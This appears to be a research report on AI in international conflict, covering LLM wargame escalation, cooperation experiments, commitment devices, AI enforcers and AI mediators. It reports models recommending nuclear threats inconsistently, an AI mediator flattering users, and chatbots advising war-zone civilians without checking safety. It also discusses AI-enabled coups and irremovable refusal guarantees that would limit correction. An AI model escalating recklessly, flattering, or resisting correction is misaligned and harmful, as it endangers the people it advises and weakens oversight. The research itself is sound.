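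Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference can't be due only to newer or better models. Payne's games lasted many turns, with a rival that retaliated and, often, a deadline at which one side would lose. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision and always offered the option of not escalating. Their test measures a model's first recommendation more reliably, but Payne's is more relevant to how a crisis can escalate out of control.

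The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three models by 4 to 8 percentage points. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of prompts the model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

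A smaller check suggests that fixed lists of options can hide models' willingness to bargain. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In the arms-control scenarios, where the original options were to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

### What happens when agents can make binding deals?

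Payne's simulated leaders could announce their intentions but could not bind themselves to them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents can. They told six language models to maximize their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. Without extra rules, almost all of the models defected almost all the time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

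The researchers then added different rules and scored the average result on a scale from 0 percent, where everyone defects, to 100 percent, where everyone cooperates. The models scored 7 percent without extra rules, 23 to 32 percent when they could see a new partner's past behavior, 59 percent when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and 70 percent with mediators. A mediator here is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. For example, it might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. This is different from an AI system that mediates between people.

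Contracts were the most effective, at 80 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and two cooperators get 2 each. If a contract requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2, defecting brings only 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. In the experiment, the models proposed their own contracts and voted on them. When the researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the most successful models, cooperation under contracts, mediators and repeated play rose to between 90 and 100 percent.

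This is good evidence that selfish AI agents can cooperate when the rules reward it. The rules that worked best are the hardest to reproduce between states, because the experiment enforced the contracts and mediators' plans automatically. Repeated play needs no enforcer, and rival governments deal with each other repeatedly. But a race for a decisive advantage may have a last round, after which the winner no longer needs the loser's goodwill.

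The models' motives may also differ from governments' motives. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models almost never gave competitiveness as a reason for their choices. A government that cares about staying ahead of its rival might turn down a contract that benefits both if it benefits the rival more. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adds AI attackers to a simulated marketplace, which is closer to the hostile conditions an agreement between rivals would have to survive.

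### From simulated leaders to real governments

Simulated leaders face no voters and command no armies, and nobody dies when they make a mistake. It isn't obvious whether real stakes would make human leaders more careful. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may lack anything like it. But real leaders can also lose office for backing down. An earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China did compare models with people, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. This is useful evidence about the models, but the experts were also playing a game. Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models tell us little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

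No public evidence shows that any major power lets AI decide whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use, including the United States and China, which affirmed this together in 2024. But language models are entering military and diplomatic work, where they may shape the assessments and options that leaders see, so for now the experiments matter mainly as tests of AI advisers. A model that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next is an unreliable adviser in a crisis. If a model never suggests concessions, leaders could also miss a settlement that both sides would accept.

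Safe Pareto improvements are even further from use by governments, because they need negotiators who follow binding instructions that the rival can check. They might fit best where states already let machines make quick decisions, such as when patrol drones meet at a disputed border. Two governments could program their drones to break off under agreed conditions instead of firing. Such a rule could help prevent the flash war that Brundage fears, but each government would need to know that the other had installed it.

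Language models do not yet seem ready to advise on such arrangements. The Center on Long-Term Risk has the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material. It plans to test models in increasingly realistic negotiations, possibly including Payne's simulation. Testing them there could show whether models that never concede under threat would accept a harmless substitute for war.

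## Can technology make a state's promises credible?

Better negotiators cannot solve a commitment problem. In the earlier example of preventive war, B attacked because nothing would hold A to its promise once A was stronger. A device that bound A in advance would have prevented the war. In theory, computer programs can bind themselves in this way. The measures available to governments today are weak, and stronger ones require technology that has not yet been invented.

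### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each of two players might get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that chooses a move for it. One such program cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text as its own, and otherwise defects.

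When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and can then get at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the players will never meet again. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

Programs can do the same in other games. Tennenholtz proved that they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Many outcomes usually meet this condition. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual defection also remains stable. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, programs could hold both states to any split in the bargaining range, but the states would still have to bargain over which one.

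Comparing texts is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically may differ by one character. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a sturdier rule, under which a program searches mathematical proofs up to a fixed length and defects unless it finds one showing that the other program will cooperate. Nobody can exploit such a program if its logic is sound, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate too. If the length limit is high enough, two such programs will both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

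The reverse rule, to cooperate unless there is proof that the other program will defect, is riskier. A program that can search only proofs of up to ten characters will cooperate even with an opponent that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, the program finds the proof and defects too. A government that trusts its rival until inspectors find a violation has a similar weakness if the inspectors can see very little.

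Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent to predict its move. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other endlessly. The method works even on programs that are hard to interpret, as many AI systems are. It gets harder with three players, because every simulation can set off two more.

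### Why a government is not such a program

The comparison between states and programs has some basis. Duclaux and colleagues list constitutions and company bylaws alongside software as devices that could commit a player in this way. Dafoe and colleagues give an example from American law in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each US state that joins promises its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states make the same promise. The compact is a conditional commitment in public text, much like a program that cooperates only with a copy of itself.

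But reading a country's constitution does not reveal what its cabinet will do in a crisis. Critch and colleagues assume that each institution can see the other's true operating procedures, whereas governments keep their war plans secret and argue about what their own laws mean. A government can also replace its leaders or change its laws between making a promise and having to keep it, while a submitted program stays the same after the other side reads it.

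Partial openness may still help. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a belief about which program they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable. It also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population and displaced others. This is encouraging because no government will ever open itself completely. However, the players in these experiments know every program a rival could submit, and governments have no such list.

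Inside a country, commitment devices for AI agents could build on existing institutions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to human commitment devices such as legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have done their part. Between rival governments, though, the credibility of a promise depends largely on how each can punish the other for cheating.

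### Voluntary promises in a race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which developers can punish each other for breaking promises. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or skips them to save money and move *s* times as fast. A developer that skips them in every round has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

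If both developers are reckless, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. When the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, both do better by being careful if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, meaning that *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a reckless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize. A developer equally likely to face a careful or a reckless rival therefore wins, on average, three times as large a share of the prize by being reckless. As a result, careful behavior spreads on its own only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

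Suppose two developers are racing, and recklessness makes either one 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent, both gain from being reckless. Above about 78 percent, they tend to be careful without outside intervention. Between those figures, both would be better off being careful, but they tend to be reckless anyway.

Han and colleagues then let two developers promise in advance to follow the precautions. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, though a partner who does this also loses some speed. Nobody can punish a developer for refusing to promise, but a developer who wanted a deal then skips the precautions too, so refusing doesn't give the other an easy win.

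The researchers calculated how such strategies would spread if developers copied whoever was doing well. Voluntary promises made recklessness less common in the middle range of risk, especially when punishment was too inefficient to work well by itself. When the risk was low, punishing all risk-takers suppressed useful risk-taking, but voluntary promises did not. Some cheaters survived if punishing them also did the punisher considerable harm.

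The agreement appeals to states because nobody has to impose it on unwilling governments. But the model assumes that cheaters get caught and that their partners can slow them down. A government might try to slow a rival by cutting off its supply of chips, but this would do little if the rival was about to win. The model also assumes that only the reckless developer suffers in a disaster, while a loss of control over superintelligence could ruin everyone. And its strategies spread by imitation among 100 developers, whereas two great powers may race only once.

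### Proving good intentions before gaining power

The hardest promise for a state to make credible is that it won't threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI gives it a decisive strategic advantage. That promise could keep rivals from starting a preventive war. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make it credible, and they see two special obstacles.

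One obstacle to credible promises has been called the power-shift problem. A promise by the United States has to hold in a future where the country is far stronger, and a penalty that would hurt it today might then mean little. For example, if AI made the American economy many times larger, losing a few hundred billion dollars would be a small price for dominating the world.

The type-shift problem is that intentions can change. A rival might believe that the current president is peaceful and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change the current one. No official has ever held that much power, so a good record offers limited reassurance.

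Governments usually show that they mean what they say by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Weakness as proof of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops, in the usual case of showing resolve | An aggressive state would pay it too |
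| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Assets in escrow | The sum may be too small to matter |

A numerical example based on their model shows why sunk costs fail to signal restraint. Suppose war now would cost each side 20. An aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating its rival later, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avert the war. The aggressive government would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain the chance to dominate, so it can match any sacrifice the restrained government is willing to make.

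Tying hands can change what governments do in this example, although it does not reveal their intentions either, because both kinds of government would make the same pledge. If the penalty for breaking the pledge were 100 or more, even the aggressive government would keep it, and the rival would have no reason to attack. Ordinary reputational penalties are unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit, and other states might have no way left to retaliate.

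The United States can show restraint more easily if its rival is unsure whether the United States will dominate it. Suppose the rival rates the harm of domination at 100 and the harm of war now at 20, so that it attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 percent. Domination requires that a decisive advantage be possible, that the United States obtain one, and that it choose to use it. If the rival gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 34 percent and it attacks. A measure that lowered only the last figure to 40 percent would bring the total just under 20 percent, and the rival would not attack. Patell and Guest think a rival is more likely to be uncertain in this way than sure of all three steps, which is the best argument for trying imperfect measures.

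### Taking attack off the table

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft commitment devices, which change what a player wants to do, from hard ones, which remove some of its options. Tying hands and reducible costs are soft devices, because they give a state more to lose by breaking a promise. Patell and Guest also consider hard devices, which they call foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States might build AI that could not design devastating weapons or conduct major cyberattacks, or AI that had such abilities but refused to use them against other countries even when its operators asked it to.

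A guarantee of this kind would not depend on anyone's intentions, but it would be very difficult to provide. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. A rival would also need to know that the systems it could see were safe and that there were no secret ones. AI without any obvious military ability might still make scientific discoveries that lead to new weapons, and forbidding all such research would sacrifice much of AI's benefit.

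The guarantee would also have to survive from one generation of AI to the next, since AI systems increasingly help build their successors. A system might refuse to help build any successor that lacked the guarantee. But developers want to be able to correct an AI system's goals when they turn out to be wrong, and a guarantee that nobody could remove would limit that ability.

| Measure | What exists already | What is missing |
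|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | Model specifications and methods for training models on them | Reliable obedience, and proof that nobody has altered the model |
| Stronger oversight by Congress | Laws on war powers and covert action | Political support and wording that covers AI weapons |
| Escrow | Third parties that hold assets | A stake large enough, and safe from seizure |
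| Active shields | Locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear launches | Weapons that can recognize an attack and resist deception |
| Automatic degradation | Agreements under which sanctions return by default | Trustworthy detection and a trigger that nobody can disable |

Writing respect for sovereignty into a model specification could begin soon. It would be a stronger signal if changes to the specification required a public process and auditors checked for versions of the model without the rule. The government could also limit access to such versions. None of this would stop a determined president, but it would make a change of policy slower and more visible.

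Changes to American law could create similar friction. Congress could require consultation before any first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. One 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. Similar wording might not cover a strike by AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and take an hour. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for such weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the weapons were on the way.

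Under an escrow arrangement, someone else would hold American assets until the United States had kept its promise. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest's most promising suggestion is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Data centers abroad already make the basic arrangement possible. The harder problem is that a state willing to attack its main rival might attack the host at the same time.

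Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. The nearest existing devices are permissive action links, which stop people from launching a nuclear weapon without authorization. Those locks restrain individual officers, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the whole government. The government might try to trigger it by faking an attack, and an enemy might try to hide a real one. The shield would also reassure nobody if the country kept many ordinary weapons.

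A simpler restriction would be easier to trust. For instance, a missile could disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace. It would only have to determine its location, which is much easier than determining who started a war.

Under automatic degradation, a state that launched a first strike would lose valuable assets without anyone having to decide on the punishment. For example, a switch might cut power to its military data centers. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could report a serious violation, after which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. That mechanism gave governments time to respond. A similar pause before the power went off would reduce the danger from a false alarm, but an attacker might use the time to disable the switch.

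Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow, active shields or automatic degradation today, and they doubt it is obvious that it should. These measures might become attractive if preventive war seemed close. By then there might not be time to invent and test them, so anyone who wants governments to have the option would need to fund the research earlier.

### Could AI enforce a settlement between states?

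A more ambitious idea is to create an authority that can enforce promises between states. Citizens can rely on contracts because a government punishes people who break them. Independent states have sometimes created such an authority over themselves, as the American states did when they gave control of military force to a federal government. Great powers have never trusted a common institution enough to do this.

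AI systems might be able to make states' promises credible if rivals gave them control of weapons. Such a system could follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, without elections or successors. It could also receive each side's secrets to find a fair settlement, then punish whoever broke it. Rivals could start with small agreements and hand over more power as trust grew.

If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem. A declining state would no longer need to fight while it still could, because its rival could not rewrite the deal after growing stronger. But somebody would first have to build the enforcer. Each government would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in it, and inspecting its internal parameters would not fully reveal how it would behave. The two governments would also have to keep their agreement to build it during the months or years before it could punish anyone.

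The enforcer would not have to be perfect. Suppose B can expect 30 from war, the settlement offers it 40, and a treacherous enforcer would leave it with nothing. B should still accept if it thinks the chance of treachery is below 25 percent. Governments that already relied on AI to run their armed forces might find such a risk tolerable. Yet an enforcer strong enough to restrain two great powers could also overpower them, so if they were wrong about its goals, both might lose far more than the disputed prize.

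Timing is a more serious difficulty. The progress that would make an enforcer possible would also shift power between states more quickly, and nobody has shown that AI would make agreements possible before it made war tempting. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage within six months could not wait a year for a joint system. Higher stakes would give both sides more reason to negotiate, but they would also make trusting the wrong deal more dangerous. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to face the most pressure to betray each other when the stakes are high.

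A settlement that prevented war might still be a bad one. It would reflect the distribution of power when the rivals signed it, and leaders might use the settlement to protect themselves permanently. *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes how military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need human supporters. If leaders like these negotiated the settlement, the enforcer might protect each of them from their own citizens as well as from foreign armies. Allowing later generations to revise the rules would reduce this danger, but each state would then worry about how its rival might revise them.

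### When better promises make conflict worse

A tool that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Suppose that in the dispute over a prize worth 100, A and B would normally settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. A then uses the tool to bind itself to fight unless it receives 69. B gives in, because accepting 31 is better than fighting for an expected 30. The two would have settled anyway, so the tool has moved 9 from B to A without preventing a war.

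B has the same incentive. If B binds itself to demand 49 before learning what A has done, the two will fight, because their demands are incompatible, like those of the AI systems that each insisted on 60 percent. Each side therefore wants to commit first, which can lead to a commitment race that leaves less time to check whether a commitment is sensible or conflicts with someone else's.

Allowing people to cancel a commitment would make mistakes less dangerous, but it would also make the commitment less credible. Hammond and colleagues point out that this gives governments a reason to hand commitments over to AI agents that nobody can overrule. In a large network, a few agents carrying out their commitments could trigger those of many others, much as a local war can draw in one ally after another. Simply making commitments conditional does not help, because threats ("I will attack unless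 you surrender") can be conditional as well as offers to cooperate ("I will disarm if you do").

The ability to make lasting promises can also attract threats, because it makes a government easier to blackmail into making one.

Researchers have only begun to measure how good AI systems are at coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's first grant for early-career researchers provides Sophia Hatz with 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025 and 2026 to measure this ability and model how the risks grow as it increases. Smith, Guo and colleagues, including Hatz, found in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) that coercion between AI agents had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception. Threats between governments have armies and economies behind them, so this is only weak evidence about how AI would affect coercion between states.

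Patell and Guest suggest concentrating on commitment devices that apply only to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, because these are less useful for coercion. A missile that cannot enter a rival's airspace eases that rival's fear of attack but gives it no new way to extract money or territory. A general-purpose device that could bind a government to anything would be more powerful, but a rival could demand that the government use it to commit to almost anything.

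## Can AI mediators help governments settle a dispute?

A government that would never let an AI system enforce its promises might still accept one as a mediator, because governments can reject anything a mediator proposes. Human mediators between states carry information, propose terms, guarantee deals and apply pressure, but software can do only some of these things.

| Mediator's task | What AI could contribute | What AI lacks |
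|---|---|---|
| Carry information | Translate, summarize and compare what each side says in private | A way to tell whether a government is being honest |
| Propose terms | Draft many possible deals and look for trades that suit both sides | A feel for what leaders can accept at home |
| Guarantee a deal | Help monitor compliance | Troops or money to respond to a violation |
| Apply pressure | Show each side what continued conflict would cost | Aid to offer or sanctions to impose |

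It is hard for a mediator to carry information between two sides when one can gain by lying to it. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or only 2. A settlement can give A between 50 and 70 in the first case and between 50 and 62 in the second. Suppose B tells a mediator its cost, and the mediator proposes the midpoint of the matching range. B receives 40 if it reports a cost of 10 and 44 if it reports 2. B will therefore report 2 whatever its true cost is, so the mediator learns nothing from the report.

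The mediator could discourage B from lying by sometimes abandoning the talks when B makes the tougher claim, a cost of 2. If it did so about 29 percent of the time, and war followed, B would gain nothing by hiding a cost of 10. But few governments would want a mediator that sometimes lets a war happen to keep them honest. A more intelligent mediator would face the same problem unless it had its own evidence about B's costs.

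Mediators are more likely to succeed when the two sides care most about different things. If one government cares most about fishing rights and the other about where warships may sail, each can give up what it values less. Both then have some reason to be truthful about their priorities, although each may still exaggerate how much it would lose by making a concession.

Negotiations are also about more than interests. Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), which drew on consultations with senior mediators, officials and technology companies, warns that people in armed conflicts rarely decide by weighing costs and benefits alone. Settlements depend on relationships that take time to build, so a tool that hurries the parties toward an efficient deal could do harm.

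### How well does human mediation work?

Sixty percent of wars end in some form of compromise, according to *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That figure doesn't measure how many of the settlements mediators brought about. Research reviewed in the report suggests that mediators who don't use coercion can soften the two sides' war aims. Agreements are less likely to last if they leave out an important party, and outside monitoring and security guarantees can help them survive.

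A mediator's effect is difficult to measure because mediators tend to get the harder cases. Suppose governments settle 70 percent of easy disputes and 20 percent of hard ones by themselves, and a mediator would raise the rate for hard ones to 40 percent. If mediators worked only on hard disputes, 40 percent of mediated disputes would be settled, compared with 70 percent of unmediated ones, even though mediation had doubled the chance of settling a hard dispute. The political scientists Scott Gartner and Jacob Bercovitch found in 2006 that this selection helps explain why many mediated settlements are short-lived.

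In a 2008 study of international crises, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley found that mediation improved the chances of peace at first but could make peace more fragile later, especially when the mediator had used leverage over the parties. An agreement that depends on a mediator's threats or rewards may collapse when the mediator loses interest. An AI mediator without such leverage would avoid this problem but would also fail to get some agreements that a powerful state could.

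### Experiments with ordinary people

The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024 after trials with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Members of small groups first wrote down their opinions on a divisive political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how much each member would like them. Members then read and criticized the most promising statements, and the system used their criticisms to revise its draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

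This is good evidence that AI can find words that people with different opinions will endorse. It is weaker evidence about disputes between states, because the participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. A government that accepts 40 of a prize instead of 50 takes a real loss, which good wording doesn't reduce.

Later experiments were closer to negotiation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested an AI system that prepares people for mediation by helping them work out what they want and where they could give way. Human mediators often skip this step. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34 percent skipped substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases and 61 percent in family cases.

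The system has four modules, each running on GPT-4o. One predicts the person's preferences and another holds the conversation. A third checks every message before the person sees it, and the last writes a report for the human mediator. Thirty-eight students imagined being in a dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either the AI or a professional mediator, then rated the experience on a five-point scale.

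| Result | AI | Human mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator, before and after | 2.80 → 3.47 | 3.09 → 3.73 |
| Confidence in a good outcome for all, before and after | 3.27 → 4.07 | 3.18 → 3.91 |
| Average error in judging students' preferences | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Share of messages that affirmed the student's views | 36.6% | 18.9% |
| Change in how important the issues seemed to the student | +0.20 | −0.36 |

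The AI identified the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, and the students trusted it about as much. But it also agreed with them much more often. Students who talked to a human became more flexible, while those who talked to the AI came to see the disputed issues as more important. If AI had the same effect on a foreign minister, preparing with it could make a settlement harder to reach.

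Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if the plan failed. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 percent. The rise in trust was no longer statistically significant, although the small sample makes this hard to interpret. The flattery seems fixable, though fixing it may reduce rapport. None of the students went on to negotiate, so the experiments don't show whether either kind of preparation leads to better agreements.

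Arguments between angry people are a harder test. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, used 1,782 recorded conversations in which volunteers played a buyer and a seller quarreling over a basketball jersey. At each point in a conversation, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how badly the two needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.51 for conversations that ended in deadlock and 3.16 for those that ended in agreement, so it could evidently recognize a dispute that was going wrong.

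The researchers also showed 106 people one intervention by GPT-4 and one by a human with no training in mediation, and 71 preferred GPT-4's. In another 98 disputes, a novice mediated live, and the parties did better when the novice acted more as GPT-4o would have. This could mean that the AI's approach works, or that skilled people and AI recognize the same easy opportunities to help. No AI took part in the live conversations, and the humans in these comparisons were beginners, so an experienced diplomat would be much harder to outperform.

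### Advice about real wars

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organization, tested in *AI on the Frontline* (2025) whether language models give sensible advice about real conflicts. It wrote three requests for help based on its work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria, and submitted them to the free versions of six products: ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude (Sonnet), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Grok (3), Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek (v3).

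Two teams of five IFIT researchers scored the 18 answers without knowing which model had written them. They assessed each answer against ten professional standards, such as checking the user's goals and warning of risks. A "strong yes" earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5, so total scores could range from −50 to 100. The pass mark was 50, equivalent to a "yes" on every standard. IFIT repeated the test a year later with the same scenarios and products, but its announcement of the results, *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), does not specify the product versions.

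| Product | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

In 2025, the models failed mainly by giving advice before asking questions. They averaged 0.1 out of 10 for checking the user's goals and 0.2 out of 10 for checking the circumstances. IFIT's *From Prompt to Peace* (2025) describes one model that urged a user to contact Arab, Christian and Turkmen leaders in Aleppo without asking whether this would be safe, and another that told a civic leader in a war zone to stay visible.

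IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) repeated two of the scenarios with an added paragraph telling the models to follow basic conflict-resolution practice. The average score rose by 17.3 points, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek passed with 59.7 and 50.3. But IFIT had based the instruction on its own scoring standards, so it partly told the models what the judges wanted. Even so, the result suggests that the models had some of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it unprompted.

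These scores are a rough guide. Each model answered each request only once. Language models can give different answers to the same question, as Jensen and colleagues found in simulated crises, so Gemini's 7-point fall could be partly chance. IFIT did not score human advisers on the same scenarios. The requests came from the kind of people IFIT helps, such as local civic leaders, who need different advice than a government with its own intelligence service does. The models' habit of answering too soon would still be a serious fault in a mediator, whose first job is to find out what the parties want.

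### What mediators already do with AI

Professional mediators already use AI to summarize documents, translate and search, according to Miloš Strugar, co-founder of the peacebuilding organization Conflux (interviewed in Pretti 2026, *Peacemaking and conflict mediation*). Some have also used it to consult large numbers of people. In Sudan's Tagadom process, more than 6,500 citizens contributed to a political dialogue through AI-assisted platforms, according to the University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker*. This let people who weren't in the room contribute, including Sudanese living abroad, but the dialogue was not a negotiation between governments.

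Mediators want to proceed slowly with AI. CSIS and the Doha Forum, an annual diplomatic conference in Qatar, held a workshop for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report that the mediators struggled most with scattered information and with the number of groups involved in a conflict. They worried that AI might leak secrets, misrepresent a party or damage trust. The report recommends tests designed for mediation, training for mediators, and a small pilot of a tool for exploring scenarios. It also recommends that mediators stay in control throughout.

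CSIS has also used AI to draft terms for ending the war in Ukraine. Its researchers gave language models the texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. The models looked up relevant passages before answering, which reduces invented facts. They identified territory, security guarantees and Ukraine's relationship with NATO as the central issues, but diplomats working on the war would already have known this.

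The draft agreements were less convincing. The minimal version required Russian forces to withdraw from Ukraine but left competing territorial claims unresolved and gave Ukraine no security guarantees. The most ambitious version proposed a mutual defense pact between Ukraine and Russia, despite the war between them. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the result kept Ukraine nonaligned but left it free to join NATO, which CSIS notes is an apparent contradiction. These drafts might help analysts think of alternatives, but experts would have to correct them before anyone could use them in talks.

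A mediator cannot find a settlement if there are no terms that both sides would accept. Better drafting would therefore not have solved the main problem with the Trump administration's November 2025 peace plan for Ukraine. When the plan appeared, Jensen and Atalan used expert ratings in *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* to judge how far each side could move. Ukraine seemed to have very little room to negotiate on terms like those in the plan. Jensen and Atalan expected the provisions on territory, Ukrainian military power and amnesty to be the most likely to make it fail.

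### Can a government trust a mediator that its rival built?

The most capable AI models come from American and Chinese companies, so at least one side in a dispute between the two countries would probably have to use a foreign mediator. That side would have reason to fear bias and spying.

A biased mediator could favor one side with proposals that still seem reasonable. If war would cost B 10 in the dispute over the prize, a mediator that always suggested 69 for A would still be offering peace, but it would give A almost all of the gains. B could reject the proposal, but it might not know that a fairer one was available. The bias could also be accidental. NPR's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports tests in which GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 percent of scenarios, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favored escalation up to 45 percent of the time. Rivals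 might therefore have to negotiate over which model to use before it could mediate their dispute.

Unequal data can also bias an AI mediator. Project Didi, which began with language from the years before Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement, tries to detect when two peoples are ready to make peace. Its developers adapted it to Israel's war in Gaza, but The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) reported that they were not yet using the Palestinian model. This was partly because language models worked better in Hebrew than in Arabic, and partly because the developers had gathered less data from Palestinian media. If a mediator is much less accurate about one public than the other, it may be wrong about what that public can accept, even if nobody intended to favor either side.

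A tool's builders may also want it to serve one side. CSIS warns that, without careful instructions, AI may suggest compromises that suit neither the United States nor Ukraine, and advises users to keep the results in line with Ukraine's core interests. This makes sense for a tool that advises Ukraine and its allies, but Russia could hardly accept it as a neutral mediator. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy notes that Pentagon money has supported the CSIS lab's experiments with AI for peace agreements, although CSIS paid for the Ukraine report out of general funds.

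Spying is the harder problem because a government can't take back a leaked secret, whereas it can reject a bad proposal. Suppose B would lose 10 by fighting a war, and expects 37 if it negotiates without a mediator, allowing for the chance that talks fail. With a secure mediator, it would get 40. If the mediator leaks B's true position, A will demand 69 and leave B with 31. B should use the mediator only if it thinks the chance of a leak is below one in three. If B would also have to reveal military secrets, a leak could do it far more harm, and even a small risk might be too much.

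Governments could reduce the risk by running the mediator on computers in a neutral country, cut off from the internet. They could choose a model with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that each side could study its own copy. Neither step rules out a hidden flaw. More simply, each side could give the mediator only information that the other side could safely learn, but the mediator would then have little more information than a well-informed journalist.

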